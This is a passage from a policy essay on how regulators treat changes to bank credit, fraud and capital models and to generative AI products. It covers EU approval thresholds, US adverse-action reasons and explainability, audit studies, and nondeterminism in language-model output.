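The case for relief is strongest for stable models, where a yearly review can cost a lot and reveal little. For models that change often, the old standard was less clear than its defenders suggest, because nobody had defined a material change and the OCC let each bank decide how often to validate. But comparing old and new versions and logging code changes were clear, fairly cheap and especially useful practices for these models, and the agencies could have kept both without restoring annual reviews. Davis Polk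 and Orrick give no figures on how many good updates the old guidance delayed or how many bad ones it stopped, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Examiners have begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely. Later in the year the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. It covers fraud detection and credit decisions, and has sections on testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Banks may therefore learn more about supervisors' expectations from examinations than from the April guidance.

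### Retraining limits that a bank writes for itself

A bank can fill the gap by setting its own limits on retraining. Suppose the bank in the example lets software retrain its fraud model every week and release the new version without a person's approval, under these rules:

- **Data:** The software uses the bank's own card payments from the past year, but leaves out the latest four weeks, because customers have not yet reported all the fraud in them. It keeps the most recent remaining week for testing. It may not add inputs, and it stops if any input is missing from more than 1% of payments.
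- **Tests:** While holding 0.5% of payments, the new version must catch at least 68% of the reported fraud in the test week. The bank must also be able to rule out a loss of more than 1 percentage point against the version in use.
- **Rollback:** The previous version keeps scoring payments in the background. If the new version holds more than 420 payments in an hour when the previous one would have held about 300, the software restores the previous version and alerts staff.
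- **Stopping:** Retraining stops after two failed tests in a row. A new input or a different kind of model needs full validation.

The bank has far more test data than most device makers. If customers have reported 90% of the fraud after four weeks, the test week contains 9,000 known cases. If the two versions disagree on 5% of them, the measured difference typically varies by about 0.24 percentage points by chance. If the test allows a 5% risk of a false pass, a new version can miss up to about 55 more frauds than the current one and still pass. The maker of the X-ray program in the earlier example needed over three months to collect enough misplaced tubes for one such test.

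If every new version were truly 1 point worse than the one in use, two or three would still pass by luck in a year of 52 tests. Versions with smaller losses would pass more often, and those losses could add up. The 68% minimum limits the total loss because it doesn't depend on the current version's score.

Running both versions also helps show whether restoring the old one is the right response. If both suddenly flag more payments to be held, criminals may be attacking the bank's cards. Restoring the old version would not help then, so the software should leave the decision to staff. Rollback protects later customers, but it can't help someone whose payment the bad version has already held.

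Before the bank switches this system on, its validators can replay two years of past payments and see which of the 104 weekly versions the rules would have released. They can also deliberately corrupt some of the data, as Afdideh and colleagues did in their sepsis experiment, to check that the rules reject the resulting versions.

These limits resemble a device change plan, but no supervisor approves them beforehand and the public sees no summary of them. If a device maker departs from its plan, selling the device generally becomes illegal. A bank that ignores its limits breaks its own policy, and an examiner who finds out later can criticise it only if the practice was unsafe or broke the law.

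The bank can also change its limits without a submission. This largely avoids the main objection to device plans, which is that makers cannot foresee every useful change. If the bank's analysts find that fraud is more likely when the customer and merchant are in different time zones, the validators could approve the new input within weeks.

The same freedom lets the bank relax a rule when it becomes inconvenient. If a new version catches only 67.5% of fraud just before the holiday season, the card business might ask to lower the minimum to 66%. The validators can refuse only if the bank has given them that power. An examiner might not see the decision until the new version has scored tens of millions of payments.

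## Bank models that need approval before they change

A bank loses money when its fraud model misses fraud, so it has good reason to keep the model accurate. It has less reason to do so for a model that sets how much capital it must hold, because it gains when that model estimates lower risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are calculated by multiplying each of the bank's loans and other exposures by a weight for its risk and adding up the results. With permission, a bank can calculate these weights from its own estimates of how often borrowers default and how much it then loses. If the estimates fall, the bank can lend more or pay higher dividends with the same capital, even if its borrowers are no safer.

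US banks also need approval for certain capital models, but the EU has more detailed rules on changing them. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reviewed their models between 2016 and 2021 to reduce differences in risk-weighted assets that did not reflect real differences in risk.

### How the EU sorts changes

Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to credit-risk models partly by how much they reduce risk-weighted assets and partly by what the bank is changing. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, proposed a revision in March 2026. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keeps the main percentage thresholds but shortens the list of changes that need approval regardless of size. KPMG, a consultancy, notes that the new criteria apply only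 after the EU has endorsed and published them.

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted assets | Examples in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval first | 15% or more for the loans the model covers, or 1.5% or more of the whole group's credit total | Replacing a linear model with a neural network |
| Give two months' notice | 5% or more for the loans the model covers | Adding an input; dropping years of data; making validation more lenient |
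| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Anything smaller | Recalibrating with the latest year of data; making validation stricter |

A bank must use the strictest route that applies. During the two-month notice period, the supervisor can object by reclassifying the change as one that needs approval. Increases in risk-weighted assets don't count toward the thresholds for changing a model, so a bank can make a model more cautious without crossing one, though it may still have to give notice because of what it is changing.

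The EBA draft confirms that recalibrating a model counts as a change, even if the bank has only added newer data, but that feeding current borrowers' details into an unchanged model does not. The draft also makes no exception for repairs that a supervisor has ordered, so a bank may need that supervisor's permission to make them.

Some changes would need approval even if they had no effect on capital. A bank would have to apply before switching between simple linear models, simple non-linear models and complex models such as random forests or neural networks. Moving from a random forest to a neural network would stay within the complex category. It could still need approval if it substantially changed how the model ranks borrowers, but each bank would set its own threshold for what counts as substantial.

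A bank would need approval to use an existing model for new kinds of loans unless it could show that the model's data represented the new borrowers. Even then, it would need approval if the new loans added 15% or more to the risk-weighted assets the model covers. A lender that reused its car-loan score for credit cards could face both tests.

Models of market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, have separate rules. The EBA (2024) announced final draft standards under which banks would need approval for material changes to these models and would give four weeks' notice of other changes. The EU published the resulting regulation in October 2025, according to a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Delegated Regulation on RTS for materiality assessment for alternative internal model changes* (2025).

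### A mortgage model crosses the threshold

Suppose a bank has €40 billion of mortgages and €200 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk across the group. Its model gives every mortgage a 1% chance of default within a year, and the bank expects to lose 20% of the loan when a borrower defaults. EU law turns these estimates into a risk weight with this formula:

risk weight = 12.5 × LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

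PD is the probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank loses. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and the law sets it at 0.15 for mortgages. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The formula estimates losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, then subtracts the losses the bank expects in an ordinary year. Here it gives a risk weight of 25%, so the mortgages count as €10 billion of risk-weighted assets.

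The bank calculated the 1% default rate from ten years of data, including two crisis years in which 2% of borrowers defaulted. It considers three ways to recalibrate the model:

| Recalibration | New default estimate | Mortgage risk-weighted assets | Fall | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a new year with a 0.45% default rate | 0.95% | €9.7 billion | 3% | Report afterwards |
| Drop one crisis year | 0.89% | €9.3 billion | 8% | Two months' notice |
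| Drop both crisis years | 0.75% | €8.3 billion | 18% | Approval |

Dropping both crisis years crosses the 15% threshold for the mortgage model, although it reduces the group's total by only 0.9%. At a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need about €140 million less capital. Its borrowers would be no safer, and the bank would have to justify ignoring the worst years. The same reduction would also cross the threshold if defaults had fallen because borrowers were safer. The size test identifies changes that save the bank a lot of capital, and the supervisor has to decide whether the saving is justified.

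### The queue for approval

In its 2026 report the EBA acknowledged that the old rules had classed too many changes as material. Reviewing applications left supervisors less time to investigate emerging risks, and banks waited longer to improve their models or fix known faults. Banks told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years.

The EBA gave no average waiting time. Grant Thornton, a consultancy, surveyed nine UK banks about barriers to using internal models and reported that approval took more than 18 months on average. This figure is a poor guide to how long a recalibration takes, because it came from a small group's general comments about adopting such models.

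The ECB (2026) reported conducting 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025. More than 90% began because a bank had asked to use a model for the first time or to make a material change to one, including changes that addressed earlier findings. Banks often had to run the old and new models side by side while they waited for approval.

The queue can also affect lending. A bank must use its capital model's ratings to manage risk and grant credit, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary of the ECB's guides by the consultancy Management Solutions. If an updated capital model has to wait for approval, the bank may therefore keep using outdated ratings in lending decisions or have to explain why it uses different ones.

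Since October 1, 2026, the ECB has let banks use a materially changed credit model soon after they submit a complete application. The bank must be ready to implement the change, and its own control function must credibly confirm that the model meets the rules. The ECB no longer investigates every material change on site, but it can still make a bank wait in "sensitive cases".

Until the ECB has investigated the new model on site, the bank's risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their current level. If the bank in the example dropped both crisis years under this procedure, its mortgage risk-weighted assets would fall only to about €9.8 billion, not to €8.3 billion. It would save about €16 million of capital at first, rather than €140 million.

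This is a sensible way to reduce the drawbacks of waiting. The bank can start using better predictions almost immediately, while the ECB withholds most of the financial reward until it has checked them. The floor also gives banks less reason to submit changes meant mainly to save capital. But it depends on the old risk weights, so it offers little protection if the old model had drifted and was already understating risk.

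Banks also take on a new risk because, KPMG warns, a later investigation could force them to reverse a change already in use. KPMG adds that the ECB has not clearly defined sensitive cases, so supervisors keep some discretion over who gets the faster route. Banks with a record of weak controls may gain little.

### Machine learning and retraining

In July 2025, the ECB clarified its expectations for machine learning in a revised guide to internal models (ECB, 2025). A June 2026 update left them unchanged, according to a note by Management Solutions. The guide covers machine-learning techniques that are highly complex and non-linear, have many parameters and need a lot of data. The ECB expects closer checks where these techniques matter more to the final estimate.

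A bank has to justify a model's complexity as well as its accuracy. Management Solutions reports that validators should test the model on borrowers and periods outside its training data, and check whether the results depend on arbitrary design choices or on randomness in training. For example, the bank would need to know how often two training runs on the same data put a borrower in different risk grades. The bank should also record the random seeds and the order of the data so that someone else can reproduce the model.

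The ECB also wants explanations that suit the people who use them. A credit officer might need to know why one company's rating fell, while a validator would need to know whether the model generally relies too heavily on one input. Because many explanation tools are themselves models, the bank has to document their limits and assess them at least once a year.

Management Solutions reports that, under the guide, internal auditors should typically include a detailed review of complex or "dynamic" machine-learning models in their annual plan. It reports no fixed retraining interval.

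Industry respondents told the EBA that treating every recalibration as a change could discourage banks from developing machine learning. The EBA replied by citing its 2023 report on the subject, which recommends that banks analyse in detail why a model needs frequent updates. A break in economic conditions, in the bank's processes or in its data could justify an update. But credit risk is not supposed to change as often as market risk, so a model's parameters should generally be stable.

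Under the draft, weekly retraining would be close to impossible. Re-estimating a model on new data requires two months' notice unless the bank only adds the latest observations once a year, and weekly retraining appears to exceed that limit. By the time the bank could use one version, it would have trained about eight newer ones.

The EBA has a good case against frequently retraining most credit models, since new defaults arrive too slowly to justify it. Retraining on recent defaults could also make capital requirements fall during a boom and rise in a recession, when banks find it hardest to raise money.

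The case is weaker after a sudden break, such as the pandemic payment relief that made clean credit records less reliable. The EBA accepts such a break as a reason to update, but under the draft a bank that added an input for payment relief would still have to give two months' notice. A bank could agree with its supervisor beforehand how it would respond to such an event, but the draft has no procedure for letting that agreement replace the notice.

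### Britain and Canada

Britain inherited the 2014 regulation from the EU. Its Article 5, *Changes to the IRB approach not considered material* (2014), has the same 5% threshold and two months' notice. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks use their own estimates of credit risk.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, also has a broader statement on model risk, SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, but covers all their models, including those for fraud and lending. A bank sorts its models by importance and complexity and arranges independent validation to suit each one. To judge complexity, it may consider whether people can explain the model and whether the model uses unstructured data such as text.

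SS1/23 does not give a percentage that makes a change material or an interval for retraining, so the bank has to settle both questions in its own policies. If a model recalibrates itself every night, for instance, the policy needs a test for when many small adjustments have produced a model that nobody has validated. The bank could compare each version with the last one its validators examined, and ask them to review the model again when more than 5% of borrowers have moved to a different risk grade.

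Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on May 1, 2027. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the country's federal supervisor, wrote it for banks and insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods. E-23 covers a model from design to retirement, with a review before use and monitoring afterwards.

E-23 doesn't use capital thresholds either. Under E-23, firms should rate each model's risk, taking into account its level of autonomy among other factors. A lending model that retrains itself could therefore be rated riskier than an otherwise similar model that staff update once a year, and so face more frequent monitoring and stricter internal approval. In both countries, a bank still needs its supervisor's permission for material changes to capital models, but for other models it has much the same freedom as a US bank.

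### Measured effects and promised changes

The EU's capital thresholds let some bank model updates go ahead without prior approval, based on how much they reduce risk-weighted assets. A device maker's change plan instead allows updates that the maker described in advance, if the new version passes the agreed tests.

Unlike change plans, thresholds can deal with changes that nobody foresaw. If a bank discovers that a new input improves its mortgage model, it can measure the effect on capital and use the thresholds to determine whether the change needs approval.

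But a change can make a model much worse without affecting total capital. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a 0.5% chance of default and half have a 1.5% chance, and all the loans are the same size. An update that swapped the two groups' estimates would leave risk-weighted assets unchanged, but the bank would offer its lowest rates to its riskiest borrowers. A device change plan with a proper accuracy test would block that update.

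The EBA considered relying on size alone and estimated that this would have cut the number of material changes by about 70%. It rejected the idea because the effect of a fundamental change may appear only at another stage of the economic cycle. Lowering the thresholds would not have helped, since it would mostly have caught changes that did not need a supervisor's attention. Banks must get approval when an update substantially changes how borrowers rank. This requirement would probably catch the swapped estimates, but that depends on the threshold the bank has chosen.

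Small reductions can also add up, which is another form of bio-creep. If annual recalibrations each cut a model's risk-weighted assets by 4.9%, the total fall after four years is 18%, although no single step reached even the 5% threshold for advance notice. The draft tells banks to treat modifications of the same nature as one change, but it is unclear whether this covers successive annual updates based on new data. Comparing each version with the original would help here too.

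A single change can also stay below the group threshold if it affects several models, because the draft requires banks to measure each model separately. Suppose the bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets changes how it identifies defaults, and this reduces the risk-weighted assets under each of three models by 10%, from €20 billion to €18 billion. Each fall is 1% of the group total, below the 1.5% threshold, but together they reduce the total by 3%. The supervisor would get two months' notice and could object, but the change would not need approval under the size tests.

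A change plan has the opposite weakness, because it could let a bank lower its required capital without separate approval. If a plan allowed a bank to recalibrate its mortgage model whenever the new version predicted defaults at least as well as the old one, a version could pass that test and still reduce required capital by 18%. This problem doesn't arise with medical devices, because a device maker can't reduce its safety margin when its program's results show that patients are healthier.

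A supervisor could combine the two approaches by authorising annual recalibration under a plan that fixes the data and tests, but requiring approval if the recalibrated model produced risk-weighted assets more than 10% below those from the last version the supervisor had examined. Running both versions on the same loans would separate the effect of recalibration from changes in the bank's lending.

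Thresholds and change plans apply only when somebody changes the model. If mortgage defaults double and a bank leaves its model alone, the bank crosses no threshold even though its capital is now too low. A supervisor that relied only on applications for changes would learn least about the banks that had stopped updating their models. EU banks must therefore review their risk estimates every year, and Management Solutions reports that the ECB expects a full validation of important models at least every three years.

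## How explanation and validation duties affect the choice of lending models

A US lender needs no permission to change the model that decides who gets a loan, but it must be able to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down. Banks must also validate the model. Both tasks are easier with a short formula than with hundreds of decision trees, so these duties could lead lenders to choose simpler models. If simpler models predict less well, lenders will reject more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't.

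### How lenders give reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must state the specific reasons or explain that the applicant has a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, interprets this duty in *Comment for 1002.9*.

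The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored. A lender must cite a principal reason even if it might puzzle the applicant, such as the age of the applicant's car. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks giving more than four is unlikely to help.

Lenders developed this practice with scorecards, which award points for each factor and approve applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. In this example the pass mark is 200 and the applicant scores 170:

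| Factor | Applicant | Average for people who just pass | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 55 | 60 | 80 |
| Share of card limits used | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 55 | 58 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 170 | 205 | 243 |

The CFPB accepts two methods of choosing the reasons, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who just passed, which here are card use (20 points below) and length of history (15 below). Or it can compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which makes the top two card use (30 below) and missed payments (25 below). Even with a simple model, a lender can therefore lawfully give either of two different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

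A complex model doesn't assign fixed points to each factor, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Many lenders use Shapley values, a game theory method that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk of default on average. Knowing only that an applicant has nearly used up their card limits raises the prediction to 6%, knowing only that their credit history is short raises it to 5%, and knowing both raises it to 12%. Card use adds 2 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5. Short history adds an average of 3.5, so card use is the main reason for the higher prediction. On a scorecard, Shapley values measured against all applicants give the same gaps as the CFPB's second method.

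Retraining can change the main reason for a decision without changing the decision. Suppose the new version predicts 5.5% from card use alone, 5.7% from short history alone, and still 12% from both. Card use now contributes 3.9 points and short history 4.1, so short history is now the main reason, although the applicant's predicted risk is the same. This happens most easily when inputs overlap, such as the number of missed payments and the number of accounts ever in arrears, because retraining can shift weight from one to the other without making the predictions worse.

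Regulation B doesn't require reasons to stay the same between versions of a model. The lender has to report the reasons that applied under the version it used, so it needs to keep that version and the averages it compared the applicant with. But if the lender retrains the model between March and June, an applicant refused in March for high card use might pay off the cards, reapply in June, and be refused again for a short credit history. More frequent retraining may therefore make the reported reasons less useful as advice.

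A lender can measure this problem by rescoring last month's refusals with both versions and counting how many main reasons differ. It can also check the explanation tool. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), from FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests lending technology, assesses such tools for consistency and for fidelity, meaning whether the factors they name drive the model's predictions.

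### Which federal rules still apply

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions, however complex their algorithms were. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that they could not just tick a reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require them and make no exception for complex models.

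The CFPB made a larger change in April 2026, when it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. According to its page on *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and notes that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

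The new rule weakens lenders' legal reason to look for alternative models that predict about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Two organisations sued over the rule in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

### Auditing a model that the regulator cannot fully understand

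*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that it is usually a mistake for a regulator to allow only lending models it can read in full. In the paper's theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment, while a regulator also wants something else, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about a recession. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, but it can fit a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables and order the lender to make the coefficients match its targets. The lender complies on those variables and sets the rest of the model as it likes.

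Let f be the lender's preferred prediction, g the regulator's, and x the few variables in the regression. The regulator does better by auditing a complex model than by requiring a simple one if

min over b of E[(f − g − x·b)²] < min over b of E[(g − x·b)²]

A simple model is better only if the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the audit misses is larger than the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula can't reproduce. The audit misses more when the disagreement is large and hard to describe.

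Suppose a credit line secured on a home predicts repayment in good times but default in a recession. If the regulator checks how the model treats past defaults, it can make the lender more cautious overall, but it won't learn how the model treats these credit lines. If it checks the credit lines, it can correct the one point of disagreement without changing anything else. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer. To reduce racial gaps, the regulator should examine the variables that best predict an applicant's group. Many existing tools instead identify the variables that best summarise the model's average behaviour.

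Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model used 518 variables and boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The simple models were linear regressions on five variables. All the models predicted whether the borrower would default within 24 months, and the simulated lender approved anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. The researchers estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

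| Model | Mean squared error | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 0.0934 | 4.55 points |
| Complex, general audit | 0.1025 | 0.87 points |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.1031 | 0.04 points |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 0.1103 | 1.79 points |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 0.1142 | 1.00 points |

With the targeted audit, the complex model was more accurate and more even-handed than either simple model. This ranking held when the researchers allowed ten or twenty variables instead of five. Without an audit, however, the complex model had by far the widest gap, so a regulator that permitted complexity without an effective audit would have widened the gap.

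The simple models are a weak standard of comparison. An ordinary commercial credit score, used alone, had an error of 0.1031 on the same data, lower than that of both five-variable models and equal to that of the complex model after its targeted audit. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959. Most of the simple models' lost accuracy therefore came from discarding 513 variables, and little from using a linear formula.

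In a second test, Blattner and colleagues modeled a regulator worried about a recession. They assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed would all repay in good times and all default in bad times. The regulator cared only about bad times, while the lender gave them a weight of 20%. The targeted audit reduced the error in bad times from 0.178 to 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. Under the lender's weights, the lender's error would be 0.131 with the audit, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with a simple model it chose itself. The lender therefore gains from the audit only if the regulator would otherwise impose its simple model.

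The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and can work out its own ideal model. An examiner would need the lender's records, skilled staff and the legal power to set the coefficients. The CFPB no longer accepts the legal doctrine that would justify ordering a lender to use particular coefficients to address racial gaps. A bank's own validators could still use the method, and it suits models that change often because software can recalculate the few coefficients for each new version.

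### How much accuracy a readable model loses

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that well-designed interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones when data come in meaningful columns, as credit records do. A data set usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and some are likely to be simple. Rudin also objected to explaining opaque models afterwards, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere.

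For a 2018 contest run by FICO, a company that produces credit scores, Rudin and colleagues built a model of home-equity lending that groups related factors into small scores and then adds these up. They reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. The reasons for rejecting an applicant come directly from the calculation.

Two comparisons based on credit bureau records disagree about how much complexity adds. Blattner and colleagues tested several methods on their 2012 data. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a FinRegLab study, used accounts opened in 2018 and 2019 and predicted default within 12 months. Both compared boosted trees with logistic regression, the traditional method behind scorecards, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. These are their AUROCs, the measure of how well a model ranks people by risk:

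| Model | Cards opened in 2012 | Accounts opened in 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial credit score alone | 0.8429 | 0.8662 |
| Logistic regression on credit bureau data | 0.8626 | 0.8653 |
| Boosted trees on credit bureau data | 0.8672 | 0.8831 |

The 2012 data support Rudin. Replacing a credit score with logistic regression on the full records gained about 0.020, and boosted trees gained only another 0.005. In the later data, logistic regression did no better than the credit score, while boosted trees gained 0.018. Differences in the borrowers, the inputs or the care taken over each logistic model could explain the contrast between the two results. Neither study tested the kind of carefully designed interpretable model that Rudin recommends, so 0.018 may overstate what a lender would lose by insisting on one.

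A small gain in AUROC can affect many people. Zhao and Cochran simulated a mainstream lender that approves anyone with a predicted default risk of up to 3%. With logistic regression, the lender approved 65.2% of applicants. Switching to boosted trees raised that by 2.5 percentage points and cut the share of eventual defaulters who got credit by at least 9%. Adding bank-account data to the logistic model raised approvals by only 0.5 points, and making both changes raised them by 3 points. For lenders that accept riskier borrowers, boosted trees raised approvals less and sometimes reduced them, but were even better at screening out people who went on to default.

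Zhao and Cochran found that predictions improved for every racial, ethnic and income group. This is compatible with the wider approval gap that Blattner and colleagues found, because a new model can benefit every group and still benefit some more than others. *Predictably Unequal*, a 2022 study of US mortgages by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning.

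JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the FinRegLab study, and both would benefit if regulators grew more comfortable with complex models. The sample contained few people with little or no credit history. Zhao and Cochran tested the models on accounts from the same period as the training data, so the results don't show whether boosted trees lose accuracy faster or slower than logistic regression as conditions change.

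A linear formula isn't always easy to explain either. In one regression by Blattner and colleagues, two nearly identical indicators of missing card data had coefficients of 9.50 and −9.49. Their effects almost cancel out, so together they barely change an applicant's predicted risk, but each looks very important on its own. A lender that derived its reasons from this formula without removing the duplicate could give an applicant a meaningless explanation. Lenders that want to use complex models can partly address the explanation problem by constraining the model so that, for instance, an extra missed payment can never lower the predicted risk.

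### What lenders use and what they say holds them back

Surveys of financial firms show that AI is common, but show less about its use in lending. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to use it within three years. These figures cover every use, from customer service to fraud detection, so a firm could count as a user while making all its lending decisions with a scorecard.

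Firms in that survey named data protection and privacy as the biggest regulatory constraint. The biggest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of models, followed by a shortage of skills. Almost half of the firms (46%) reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. That would make it hard to explain why a loan was refused, but firms evidently did not see it as a reason to avoid AI altogether. The Bank planned a fourth survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

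Zhao and Cochran describe US lenders' adoption of machine learning as growing but uneven. Some lenders use it only with traditional credit data because they worry about the compliance work of changing the method and the data together. Some limit their models to far fewer inputs than the researchers used. Smaller lenders may doubt that they can manage machine learning at all. Explanation and validation duties may be holding lenders back, but it may also simply be that their old systems still work and are expensive to replace.

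Complaints from industry deserve more caution. Banks were asking for lighter rules when they told the European Banking Authority that its recalibration rules could discourage machine learning. Better evidence would be a count of models that banks built, found more accurate and then abandoned because they could not explain or validate them, but no supervisor publishes one.

Some US lenders already use boosted trees for credit decisions while following Regulation B, so the duty to give reasons does not rule out such models. To isolate the duty's effect on model choice, researchers could compare similar lenders' credit models before and after a change in the rules on reasons. Comparing credit models with fraud models inside one bank would be less reliable, because fraud models have far more recent outcomes to learn from and would probably be more complex even without the duty.

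### Who loses when lenders choose simpler models

In the two comparisons based on credit bureau records, logistic regression scored between 0.005 and 0.018 lower on AUROC than boosted trees. At the upper end of that range, a mainstream lender would approve about 25 fewer people per 1,000. In the FinRegLab simulations, approvals under the newer models rose most, and most consistently, for groups that included people with recent missed payments or other negative entries on their credit records. These people would therefore be among those who lose the most approvals if lenders keep the old models. People on low and moderate incomes benefited particularly from receiving fewer loans that they would have failed to repay.

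Regulation causes only part of this loss, and that part probably falls mainly on smaller lenders and their customers. Suppose each extra loan earns $150, each default loses $5,000, and 1% of approved borrowers default. Based on the FinRegLab results, a lender with 5,000 applicants a year would make 125 more loans and avoid about three defaults, gaining roughly $33,000. A lender with a million applicants would gain about $6.7 million. If validating and explaining the complex model cost $300,000 a year, only the large lender would adopt it. The small lender could buy a score from a vendor that spreads this cost over many customers, but it would then depend on the vendor for explanations.

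Validation now puts less pressure on US banks to choose simple models, since the 2026 guidance lets them use interpretability measures and benchmarking for models whose theory is hard to evaluate. Under the draft EU rules for capital models, a bank would still need approval to replace a linear model with a neural network, so EU banks have a stronger incentive to keep the older method.

The duty to give reasons has made individual refusals easier to question. An applicant who learns that missed payments were the main reason can check whether the payments were missed. But a list of factors for one person can't show whether a model treats a whole group badly, and there is little sign that audits for such treatment have improved. Blattner and colleagues showed only in simulation how well a targeted audit might work, and the CFPB has since dropped the legal test that most directly called for one.

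Some states are giving loan applicants more information to check. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. A bank that refuses a loan will have to show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes. An applicant could then find a wrong entry even if the bank's explanation tool had not ranked it among the main reasons for the refusal.

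## Generative AI and agents under rules written for fixed models

Device makers and banks can usually tell which version of a model produced an output, test that version and keep it unchanged. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, makes all three harder. A language model with fixed parameters can give different answers to the same question. It is also usually one part of a product whose other parts keep changing, and it often belongs to another company.

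### Variation without retraining

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose a medical chatbot receives the same message about chest pain many times, and it recommends emergency care 98% of the time and wrongly suggests waiting 2% of the time. A tester who sends that message once will probably see nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the wrong advice at least once, the tester would have to send it 149 times.

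A maker can remove the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable token, but this does not guarantee repeatable output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

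The cause was the server's workload. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the program picks, which then affects the rest of the answer. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that group size made no difference, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

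Repeatable output is therefore possible, with a measurable drawback. But it is less useful in a chatbot for patients than in a program that reads X-rays, because patients describe the same symptom in many ways. A chatbot that always gives the same answer to "my chest feels tight" may still give a different answer to "there's a tightness in my chest".

Changes to the other parts of the product matter too. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell, lists changes to prompts, document retrieval, guardrails, the user interface and the logic that coordinates these parts, as well as to the model. Some products also remember earlier conversations or use outside tools, such as a hospital's records system.

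| What can change the answer | Does the product's version number capture it? |
|---|---|
| Parameters of a model that the maker runs itself | Yes |
| A supplier's model, used over the internet | Only if the maker specifies a dated version and the supplier keeps it unchanged |
| The maker's own instructions and filters | Yes, if every edit counts as a new version |
| Retrieved documents | Only if the maker freezes and numbers the collection |
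| Connected tools | The list of tools, but not the information they return |
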